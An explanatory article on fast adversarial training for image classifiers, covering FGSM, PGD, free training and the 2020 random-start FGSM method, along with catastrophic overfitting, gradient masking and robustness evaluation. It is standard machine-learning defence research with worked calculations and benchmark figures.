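# Fast adversarial training from a random start: the 2020 revival of single-step FGSM training

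## What is adversarial training, and why had its cheapest form been dismissed?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, resistant to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. An algorithm alters each batch of training images so that the current model does badly on them, and the model then learns from the altered images and their correct labels. The idea dates from 2013 and 2014, and it remains one of the few defences that strong attacks have not broken. Its main drawback is that finding good alterations can take several times as much computation as the learning itself.

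The version of adversarial training that needs the least computation finds each alteration in a single step. By 2019 most researchers regarded it as useless, because models trained that way failed under attacks that took a few more steps. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that single-step training can work if the step starts from a random point near the image instead of from the image itself.

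### Adversarial examples and the epsilon-ball

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it differs only very slightly from one the model classifies correctly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier whose designers had presented it as robust. One of their inputs was a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. After they changed its pixel values by at most 8/255 each, the classifier labelled it a dog, although a person would still see a cat. A pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255 that gives the brightness of one colour at one point, so 8/255 means at most eight levels up or down, about 3% of the range.

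The limit of 8/255 is the perturbation radius, written ε (epsilon). The epsilon-ball is the set of all perturbations δ whose entries lie between −ε and ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Geometrically, it is a cube. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and the attacker may change each one independently within this limit. Researchers usually also assume that the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

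The epsilon-ball is a research convention that makes results comparable. Real attackers need not stay inside it, and a model that resists attacks within it may have little resistance to other kinds of change.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss, ℓ, is a number that grows as the model puts less confidence in the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image x with label y by the worst loss anywhere in the epsilon-ball around it:

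$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the loss at the true inner maximum is low enough, no allowed perturbation can cause a misclassification.

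Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network because the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general). Training therefore relies on an approximation, and the dispute over single-step training is about how rough that approximation can be. Mądry and colleagues gave some reason for optimism when they attacked five images from each of two datasets, using 100,000 random starting points per image, and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. An isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist, but gradient-based search does not seem to find one.

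Once an attack has supplied a perturbation, the outer step trains the network on the perturbed image by ordinary gradient descent. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, under certain conditions, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training. However, the theorem does not justify the outer step if the attack returns a perturbation far from the worst one.

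### One step or several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It rests on pretending that the loss is linear in the pixel values. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that the entry gᵢ measures how fast the loss rises as pixel value i rises. Close to the image,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

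The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. The terms do not interact, so the attacker can maximise each one separately: move the pixel value up by the full ε where gᵢ is positive, and down by the full ε where it is negative. This gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big),$$

which raises the linear loss by ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. No other point in the epsilon-ball does better. FGSM is therefore the exact answer to the inner problem whenever the gradient stays the same throughout the ball, and only an approximation otherwise.

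The sum also explains why changes too small to notice can do so much damage. Thousands of tiny contributions add up in the same direction, whereas those from random noise cancel out on average. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on logistic regression, a simple classifier that depends on the pixels only through one weighted sum, so FGSM is exact. FGSM with a radius of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised their model's error rate at distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

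The loss of a deep network bends, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the far side of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps and computing a fresh gradient at each new position:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big)$$

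Here α (alpha) is the step size, and clipping brings any entry that has left the epsilon-ball back to its edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7, which starts from a random point and takes seven steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255. Seven steps can move a pixel value by up to 14/255, so the attack can cross much of the ball and turn back when the gradient changes sign.

The computation each method needs can be compared by counting gradients, since every gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whether it is used to change the image or the weights. Standard training computes one gradient per batch, for the weights. FGSM training computes two, one for the perturbation and one for the weights, and PGD-7 training computes eight. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that K-step PGD training generally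 takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. If FGSM training had worked, it would have needed a quarter of the computation of PGD-7 training.

### How to tell whether a model is robust

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. A stronger attack may succeed on images where that one fails, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value.

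Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack used. The model correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points compared with twenty-step PGD. The overstatement can be far larger when a model is tested with the same attack it was trained on.

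Wong and colleagues used a stronger test, PGD-50-10, which runs a fifty-step attack with step size 2/255 from each of ten random starts. An image counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly after all ten attacks.

Even a long PGD attack can fail for technical reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to PGD's fixed step size and to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

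- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses cross-entropy
- the same algorithm with a loss function that does not depend on how confident the model is
- an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all

AutoAttack counts the model as wrong on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. The variety matters, since one published CIFAR-10 model scored 79.67% under the first attack but only 41.16% under the second. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. A PGD-trained model from Mądry and colleagues fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

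Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum standard. The classifier that mistook a cat for a dog scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack around how that defence works, and the score fell to 10.9% on a sample of 100 test images. The defence used random image transformations and an unusual way of combining predictions, both of which made gradients hard to use. An ordinary adversarially trained network has neither, so AutoAttack is probably a better guide to its robustness.

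### Why researchers gave up on the single step

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM training in the same 2014 paper as the FGSM attack. Earlier work had also trained on adversarial examples but used a slow optimiser to find them, and the new method was attractive because it was faster. It gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM-perturbed ones. Training this way cut a handwritten-digit classifier's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The result looked promising, though the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

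Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. They replaced half of each batch with perturbed images, varied the perturbation radius at random up to 16/255, and trained on 50 machines. They tested the model with a single-step attack and an iterative attack, which takes many small steps, both at a radius of 16/255.

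| Test images | Standard training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single-step attack | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative attack | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Against the single step the defence looked nearly perfect. Against the iterative attack it was worth less than one percentage point.

Kurakin and colleagues trained this model with a variant of FGSM that pushed each image, in a single step, towards the class the network rated least likely. They avoided plain FGSM because a network trained on it classified 76.6% of unmodified images correctly but 87.0% of attacked ones, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, in a way so simple and predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. In their experiments, training on iterative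 examples took a great deal of computation and brought no robustness.

Mądry and colleagues had more success with iterative examples on smaller images. They found that at large radii, networks trained with FGSM did poorly on unmodified images and showed no robustness to PGD. They made an exception for small radii, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

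Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained what was going wrong in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Single-step training minimizes the loss only at the point that FGSM picks. A network can achieve a low loss there by having a low loss throughout the epsilon-ball. It can also do so with a loss surface that curves sharply right next to the image, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. Both solutions satisfy the training objective equally well, but in the second, known as gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist and the model's gradients no longer help an attacker find them.

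Tramèr and colleagues found the evidence in the ImageNet model of Kurakin and colleagues. They compared the direction of the single-step perturbation with that of a multi-step one, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.13 for a standard network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients than the standard one, so a flat loss surface could not be the reason.

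Attacks that did not use the defended model's gradient at the original image were also more effective than expected. A single-step attack computed on the defended model caused an error rate of 26.6%. The same attack computed on a different, undefended network and applied to the defended model caused 36.3%, even though it required no knowledge of that model. Adding a small random step before the gradient computation (R+FGSM, here in its least-likely-class form) raised the error rate to 64.8%.

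Gradient masking soon turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training was one of the two exceptions, and its CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). PGD training then became the main benchmark for new defences, and single-step training was seen as a standard example of a defence that only appears to work.

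### A sudden collapse

Gradient masking does not explain when the problem starts. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a network of moderate size, on CIFAR-10 with zero-start FGSM, the older form in which the step begins at the unmodified image. They used a radius of 8/255 and measured the network's test accuracy under both FGSM and PGD throughout training.

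The method worked for more than twenty epochs (passes through the training images). During that time, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was solving the inner problem about as well as the multi-step attack. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, roughly what such a network scores on unmodified images.

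Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, the model's robust accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to near zero, while the model still resists the single-step attack it trains on. Anyone who tests only the finished model sees 0% and concludes that the method never worked, when it may have worked for most of the run. Wong and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier attempts failed, which is plausible but hard to confirm from final accuracies alone. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues went further and described fast adversarial training as a return to ideas that researchers had wrongly dismissed. Zero-start training itself still has a poor reputation. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, includes it as a baseline despite its known tendency to collapse, to show whether other methods avoid the problem.

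### The position in 2019

In 2019, researchers trusted PGD training, but training the PGD-7 model for CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU). For ImageNet, one research group had used 53 GPUs and another had used 128, which put the method out of reach for most laboratories.

The best solution came from Shafahi and colleagues, whose free adversarial training uses a single backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. Wong and colleagues report that it takes about ten hours to train on CIFAR-10, but Shafahi and colleagues list 785 minutes, or about thirteen hours, for the most robust version. That version was 46.8% accurate against a twenty-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the model trained with PGD-7. On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four GPUs. The method is still used, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies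 whether robust models generate more effective attacks.

Free training produced models that were robust to PGD attacks, which was puzzling because each of its updates to the perturbation is one sign step of full size ε, the same step that FGSM training takes.

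## How does single-step training from a random start work?

Wong and colleagues traced the difference between free training and FGSM training to where each step starts. FGSM training starts every step at the unmodified image, while free training starts from the last perturbation it produced. Their method, FGSM-RS, takes a single step like FGSM training, but starts from a random point in the epsilon-ball around the image.

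### How free training works

To update the weights, a training program runs a backward pass, which computes gradients from the loss back to the first layer. Extending this pass to the input also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues take the pixel gradients from this pass, whereas PGD training runs separate passes to get them.

Their algorithm sets the perturbation δ to zero once, at the very beginning of training. For each batch, it then repeats these steps m times:

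1. Run the network on x + δ, and compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels in one backward pass.
2. Update the weights.
3. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip δ to the epsilon-ball.

The repetition, called minibatch replay, is necessary because the new perturbation is ready only after the weights have changed, so the network has to train on the same images again to learn from it. With m = 8, it trains on each batch eight times in a row, with a perturbation that changes each time. To keep the total computation constant, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of passes through the dataset by m. A run that uses as much computation as 96 standard epochs therefore makes only 12 passes through the dataset.

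Over several replays, the perturbation takes several sign steps, much as in PGD, but the weights change between steps, and each step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update. In a reply to reviewers at the NeurIPS conference, Shafahi and colleagues compared the signs of these slightly outdated gradients with those of fresh ones. The signs were almost identical after three replays.

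The algorithm does not reset δ between batches, so the last perturbation for one set of images becomes the starting point for the next. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the paper did not justify this and asked what would happen without it. *SORA* links the choice to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. If such patterns exist, a perturbation for one batch might already be partly effective on the next.

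Shafahi and colleagues gave the reviewer a simpler reason, which is that a carried-over perturbation is partly random with respect to the new images and moves the first gradient computation away from the clean image. They tested this with m = 2, where the algorithm takes only one useful step per batch and so resembles FGSM training. When they reset the perturbation to zero for each batch, the CIFAR-10 model scored 3.72% against PGD, which they attributed to gradient masking. When they reset it to random values instead, the model was about as robust as with the carried-over perturbation. Their published m = 2 model, which carries the perturbation over, scored 33.92% against twenty-step PGD.

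The variant of free training with a random reset is very close to FGSM-RS. Both compute two gradients per batch and take one sign step from a random start. The main difference is that free training also updates the weights on its first pass, when the only perturbation to the image is random noise. Shafahi and colleagues reported the result in a few lines, to defend a detail of their algorithm.

Wong and colleagues built a method on the same observation. They saw little reason why a perturbation for one batch should suit another, and guessed that the main benefit came from starting with a nonzero perturbation. If so, replay and carried-over perturbations were unnecessary, and starting from random noise would be enough.

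### The algorithm

For each batch of images x with labels y, FGSM-RS does the following:

1. **Draw a random start.** Choose a perturbation η by drawing each of its entries independently and uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. **Take one sign step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η, and move each entry by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. **Clip.** Bring any entry that has left the epsilon-ball back to its edge. The result is δ.
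4. **Update the weights.** Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and take an ordinary training step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion write the attack (steps 1 to 3) as a single formula:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),\, y)\big)\Big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon)$$

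With η = 0 and α = ε, this is zero-start FGSM. A random η changes both the starting point of the step and the gradient, which is evaluated at x + η instead of x.

Each image gets a new random start every epoch, so a 30-epoch run uses 30 starts per image. The network trains only on perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues, and later Kurakin and colleagues, mixed clean and perturbed ones. Programs usually also clip x + δ to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. Wong and colleagues leave this step out of their printed algorithm, and the calculations below ignore it too.

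Wong and colleagues recommend a step size of α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 when the radius ε is 8/255. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, notes that this was the first time anyone had set the step size of such an attack above ε. The extra length lets more pixel values reach the edge they are moving towards, which can be up to 2ε away after a random start. From a zero start, the extra length would have no effect, because clipping would undo any movement beyond ε.

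For example, suppose ε = 8 and α = 10, in units of 1/255, and the gradient for one pixel value is positive, so raising the value raises the loss. If the random start is 5 below the original value, the step takes it to +5, which is inside the ball, so clipping changes nothing. If the start is +3, the step takes it to +13 and clipping brings it back to +8, so half of the step is lost. Even from −8, the worst possible start, the step reaches +2. At this step size, every pixel value with a non-zero gradient therefore ends up at least 2/255 from its original value, in the direction of its gradient.

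### How much of the perturbation reaches the boundary

With a zero start and α = ε, every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, so the perturbation is at a corner of the cube that forms the epsilon-ball. With a random start, only some of the values reach the boundary.

If the gradient is positive, a pixel value ends on the boundary when η + α ≥ ε, which means that its start was at least ε − α. The starts are spread evenly over an interval of length 2ε, and the part above ε − α has length α, provided that α is no larger than 2ε. The share that reaches the boundary is therefore

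$$\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}.$$

A negative gradient gives the mirror image and the same share. The remaining values are spread evenly between α − ε and ε in the gradient's direction, with an average of α/2. Combining the two groups gives the average displacement in the gradient's direction:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\cdot\varepsilon + \Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\Big)\cdot\frac{\alpha}{2} \;=\; \alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{4\varepsilon}.$$

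For a radius of 8, in units of 1/255, the results are:

| Step size α | Share on the boundary | Where the other values end | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (ε) | 50% | 0 to 8 | 6.0 |
| 10 (1.25ε) | 62.5% | 2 to 8 | 6.9 |
| 16 (2ε) | 100% | – | 8.0 |

At the recommended step size, about 1,920 of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image end on the boundary, and the other 1,150 or so end inside it. Training failed at α = 2ε, where all of them end on the boundary. The perturbation is then a corner of the cube again, and the random start affects it only by changing the gradient.

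The last column gives the attack's strength under the linear approximation. If the loss were linear, zero-start FGSM would raise it as far as possible, and FGSM-RS at the recommended step size would raise it by 86% of that amount on average. By this measure, FGSM-RS trains against a weaker attack than the method it replaced. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a step of size ε from a random start could look too weak to be useful.

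Clipping causes some of the weakness. It reduces a step of 10/255 to an average change of 6.9/255 in each pixel value. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) measured how far the gradient step moves a perturbation from its random start. Clipping shortened that distance, which made the perturbations more like pure noise. They describe this as a trade-off between the size of the random start and the strength of the attack, and their method avoids it by not clipping.

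The calculation assumes that the sign of a pixel's gradient does not depend on that pixel's random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also implicitly assume this when they calculate the perturbation's length. The assumption is true for a linear loss and should be roughly true when a pixel's value has little effect on its own gradient. It fails if the loss peaks in the middle of the range, because low starts then have a positive gradient and high starts a negative one. Both move towards the middle, so fewer values reach the boundary than the formula predicts.

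### Comparing three starting points

To test their guess, Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a single FGSM step and varied only where the step began. They used a radius ε of 8/255 and a step size equal to ε, so the zero-start version was the original FGSM training. Each network trained for 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily to a peak and then falls back to zero. The table gives averages over three runs, with PGD-50-10 as the test attack.

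| Starting point | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniformly random | 85.32% | 44.01% |

The three versions are almost equally accurate on unmodified images, but only the two with non-zero starts have any robustness. All three used the same step size, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule, so the starting point must account for the difference. Increasing the step size to 10/255 then raised the random-start version's accuracy under attack to 46.06%, close to the results Shafahi and colleagues had reported for free training.

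The zero-start figure was measured on the finished network, after catastrophic overfitting. By stopping zero-start training before the collapse, Wong and colleagues reached 38.86% robust accuracy, though standard accuracy was only 71.14%. The test therefore shows that a non-zero start prevented a collapse within 30 epochs, but not that zero-start training cannot produce a robust network.

The two non-zero starts differ by only 1.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance, given three runs each and no reported spread. Still, the carried-over perturbation did not do better than random noise, as it should have if it worked because it contained a pattern that fools the network on many images.

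A more carefully chosen start might still help, and several later methods use one. For example, FGSM-PGI starts from gradient information accumulated over earlier training iterations, and FGSM-UAP starts from universal perturbations. Pan and Yao (2026) include these methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, a comparison of more than twenty fast training methods, along with the older FGSM-RS (2020) and free training (2019).

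### An earlier random start: R+FGSM

Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training succeeded mainly because it began from a non-zero start, whatever that start was. A 2017 result suggests that this conclusion was too broad. Tramèr and colleagues had put a random step before FGSM, and training with their version did not work.

R+FGSM, which takes a random step and then a single gradient step, was designed mainly to attack networks with masked gradients. Against the adversarially trained ImageNet model of Kurakin and colleagues, it caused an error rate of 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for an attack with two gradient steps. Close to the image, a step along this network's gradient helped the attack less than a step in a random direction.

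Tramèr and colleagues use α for the random step. If α instead means the gradient step, as elsewhere here, their attack has the form

$$\eta = (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \delta = \eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y)\big),$$

with α = ε/2. Here z is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, but only their signs matter. Every pixel value starts at exactly −ε/2 or +ε/2, with equal probability, and the gradient step then moves it by another ε/2. For a radius of 8 and a positive gradient, a start of −4 ends at 0 and a start of +4 ends at +8. No other result is possible. The perturbation cannot leave the epsilon-ball, so there is no need for clipping.

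In their appendix, Wong and colleagues give a different formula for this start, ε/2 multiplied by a normally distributed number, with no sign function. Taken literally, this would spread the starts over a continuous range and put about one in twenty of them outside the epsilon-ball. The omission is probably a slip, because Wong and colleagues also describe the starts as lying on a hypercube of radius ε/2 and the final values as 0 or ±ε, which fits only the version with the sign function. The formulas of de Jorge and colleagues and of *Torchattacks* also include the sign function.

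Tramèr and colleagues trained a network with R+FGSM on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Although the start was random and never zero, after 100 epochs the network was only 18.0% accurate against a twenty-step PGD attack, compared with more than 90% against R+FGSM.

FGSM-RS differs from R+FGSM in two ways. Its starts cover the whole epsilon-ball instead of two values per pixel, and its gradient step is at least twice as long. Wong and colleagues tested each change separately on MNIST, with a radius of 0.3 and pixel values from 0 to 1. They trained every combination ten times with different random seeds and used a full step of α = ε. The last column below gives the average displacement for each combination as a share of ε, which is calculated as in the previous section on boundary values rather than measured.

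| Start | Step size | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% | 50% |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% | 75% |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% | 44% |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 (FGSM-RS) | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% | 75% |

The uniform start made a much larger difference than the longer step. It raised robust accuracy by 38 percentage points with the half-size step and by 60 points with the full step. Lengthening the step added 13 points with the uniform start. With the narrower start, it lowered average accuracy by 8 points, but the results varied so much between runs that this drop may be due to chance.

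An average of about 35% with a standard deviation of 36 points means that some R+FGSM runs ended with almost no robustness while others did quite well. The single result of 18.0% from Tramèr and colleagues fits easily within that range, although they used a different network. Someone who tried R+FGSM training only once or twice could therefore have concluded either that it worked or that it didn't. With both changes, the standard deviation fell below one point.

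The last column suggests that the uniform start helps because of how the starting points are distributed, not because it makes the attack stronger. With the full step, both kinds of start give the same average displacement and the same share of pixel values on the boundary, yet robust accuracy is 86.21% with the uniform start and 26.53% with the other. With the half-size step, the uniform start gives a slightly weaker attack and still does far better. The displacement and boundary figures ignore the limits at black and white, which matter more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because most MNIST pixels are close to one or the other.

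Wong and colleagues suggest that R+FGSM fails because the network never trains on values between 0 and ±ε. This doesn't easily explain why free training produces robust networks. In the published free training algorithm, the perturbation starts at zero and moves in steps of ε, so each entry can only be −ε, 0 or ε.

MNIST is also an unusually easy test. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white makes an MNIST classifier about as robust as adversarial training does. The ablation is good evidence that R+FGSM training is unreliable and that a wider start can fix it on this dataset. It does not measure how much each change contributes on CIFAR-10, where Wong and colleagues compared other starts but not R+FGSM's.

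### The cost of an epoch

FGSM-RS needs no replay, but it lacks the shared backward pass that saves compute in free training. Like zero-start FGSM training, it needs two gradients per batch, which must be computed separately because they are taken at different points, x + η and x + δ. Drawing the random numbers adds almost no compute.

Wong and colleagues call the method "no more costly than standard training in practice" in their abstract, but they say in the main text that one epoch of it takes as much computation as two epochs of standard training. Their CIFAR-10 timings agree with the main text. An epoch of FGSM-RS took 25.4 seconds, compared with 13.1 seconds for free training, which computes one gradient per batch, as standard training does.

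The abstract makes sense only as a comparison of whole training runs. Wong and colleagues say in their introduction that their total training times roughly match those for quickly training a standard model to reasonable accuracy. A standard model would still train in about half the time on the same hardware if it ran for the same number of epochs. Whether FGSM-RS takes longer than standard training therefore depends on how many epochs each needs.

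## Where did the savings in training time come from?

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, using 15 epochs of FGSM-RS. The original PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes (almost three and a half days) on the same hardware, nearly 800 times as long. The switch to a single-step attack accounts for only a factor of about four. Most of the gap came from a smaller network and from techniques for fast standard training, which also speed up PGD training.

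### Techniques from a speed competition

DAWNBench was a competition to train networks to a set accuracy as quickly or as cheaply as possible. Its best entries trained standard CIFAR-10 classifiers in minutes and ImageNet classifiers in hours, on modest hardware. Some entries relied on tricks that suited only one problem, so Wong and colleagues picked out two techniques, a cyclic learning rate and mixed precision, that work for almost any network and need only a few extra lines of code.

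The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights from settling, and a low rate lets them settle but makes progress slow. The traditional piecewise learning rate stays constant for many epochs and then drops, usually tenfold, at set points. A cyclic learning rate changes all the time. In a run of N epochs, it rises in a straight line from zero to a peak at the halfway point and then falls back to zero. After t epochs, the rate is

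$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \left|\frac{2t}{N} - 1\right|\right).$$

With 15 epochs and a peak of 0.2, for example, the learning rate reaches 0.2 in the middle of the eighth epoch and zero at the end of the fifteenth. Networks trained this way can reach their usual accuracy on CIFAR-10 in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The trainer has to choose the number of epochs, N, in advance, because the schedule stretches to fit it. The first 10 epochs of a 30-epoch run are therefore quite different from a complete 10-epoch run, in which the rate returns to zero.

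Wong and colleagues chose the peak learning rate with a test that Smith and Topin had recommended in 2018. They set it as high as they could without making the training loss diverge, or grow out of control. The peak was 0.2 for both FGSM-RS and PGD-7, but 0.04 for free training. Wong and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that free training updates the weights eight times in a row on the same images, so a step that is slightly too large has more chance to do harm.

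Mixed precision means doing most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. This saves memory on most hardware, but it saves much time only on graphics processors with tensor cores, which are circuits built for fast 16-bit calculations. Wong and colleagues used an RTX 2080 Ti, which has tensor cores.

The main risk is that 16-bit numbers cannot represent very small values, so small gradients may round to zero. Programs usually prevent this with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. Wong and colleagues used Apex, a software library that handles these details. For ImageNet they chose a setting that keeps sensitive operations in 32 bits. For CIFAR-10 they used 16 bits more widely and turned off loss scaling, because training worked without it and ran slightly faster.

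### Dividing up the CIFAR-10 speedup

All the CIFAR-10 experiments used a version of ResNet-18 and ran on a single RTX 2080 Ti. To find the fewest epochs each training method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy, Wong and colleagues trained networks for different numbers of epochs, with three runs at each length. They also timed the original code for PGD-7 and free training on their own hardware.

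The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. A gradient pass computes one gradient for every training image, so an epoch takes eight passes with PGD-7, one with free training and two with FGSM-RS.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes | Gradient passes | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456.2 | 4,966 | 1,640 | 182 |
| Free training, original code | 205 | 197.8 | 674 | 205 | 198 |
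| PGD-7, new techniques | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 | 80 | 13.1 |
| Free training, new techniques | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 80 | 13.1 |
| FGSM-RS, new techniques | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 | 30 | 12.7 |

With the new techniques, a gradient pass takes about 13 seconds with any of the methods, so the total time depends almost entirely on the number of passes. FGSM-RS needs 30 passes, while PGD-7 and free training both need 80. PGD-7 and free training therefore now take the same time, even though free training was more than seven times as fast with the original code.

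PGD-7 training became 284 times as fast without any change to the attack. It needed 10 epochs instead of 205, and each epoch was about 14 times as fast. The reduction in epochs came mainly from the cyclic learning rate. Each epoch was faster because of mixed precision and a much narrower network than the one Mądry and colleagues had used. Wong and colleagues did not time these two changes separately on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet mixed precision alone made training at most 1.35 times as fast, so the smaller network probably accounts for most of the speedup per epoch.

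Replacing the seven attack steps with one then made training another 2.8 times as fast. Each epoch was 4.1 times as fast, close to the factor of four that the gradient count predicts, but FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs where PGD-7 needed 10:

$$\frac{104.9}{25.4} \times \frac{10}{15} \approx 4.1 \times 0.67 \approx 2.8$$

The abstract compares the six minutes with ten hours for free training, and most of that gap also comes from the new techniques and the smaller network. They made free training 39 times as fast, which left FGSM-RS ahead by a factor of 2.8. Each epoch of free training became 15 times as fast, much as with PGD-7, but the number of epochs fell only from 205 to 80. Wong and colleagues conclude that free training benefits less from the cyclic learning rate.

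The factor of 20 for the schedule is probably too high. The original PGD-7 run lasted 205 epochs because its designers chose that length, and it may have passed 45% much earlier. It ended at 45.8%, measured with a weaker attack, whereas the new runs were the shortest that reached the 45% target. The new runs' times also leave out the search for the right number of epochs and peak learning rate, which required many complete runs.

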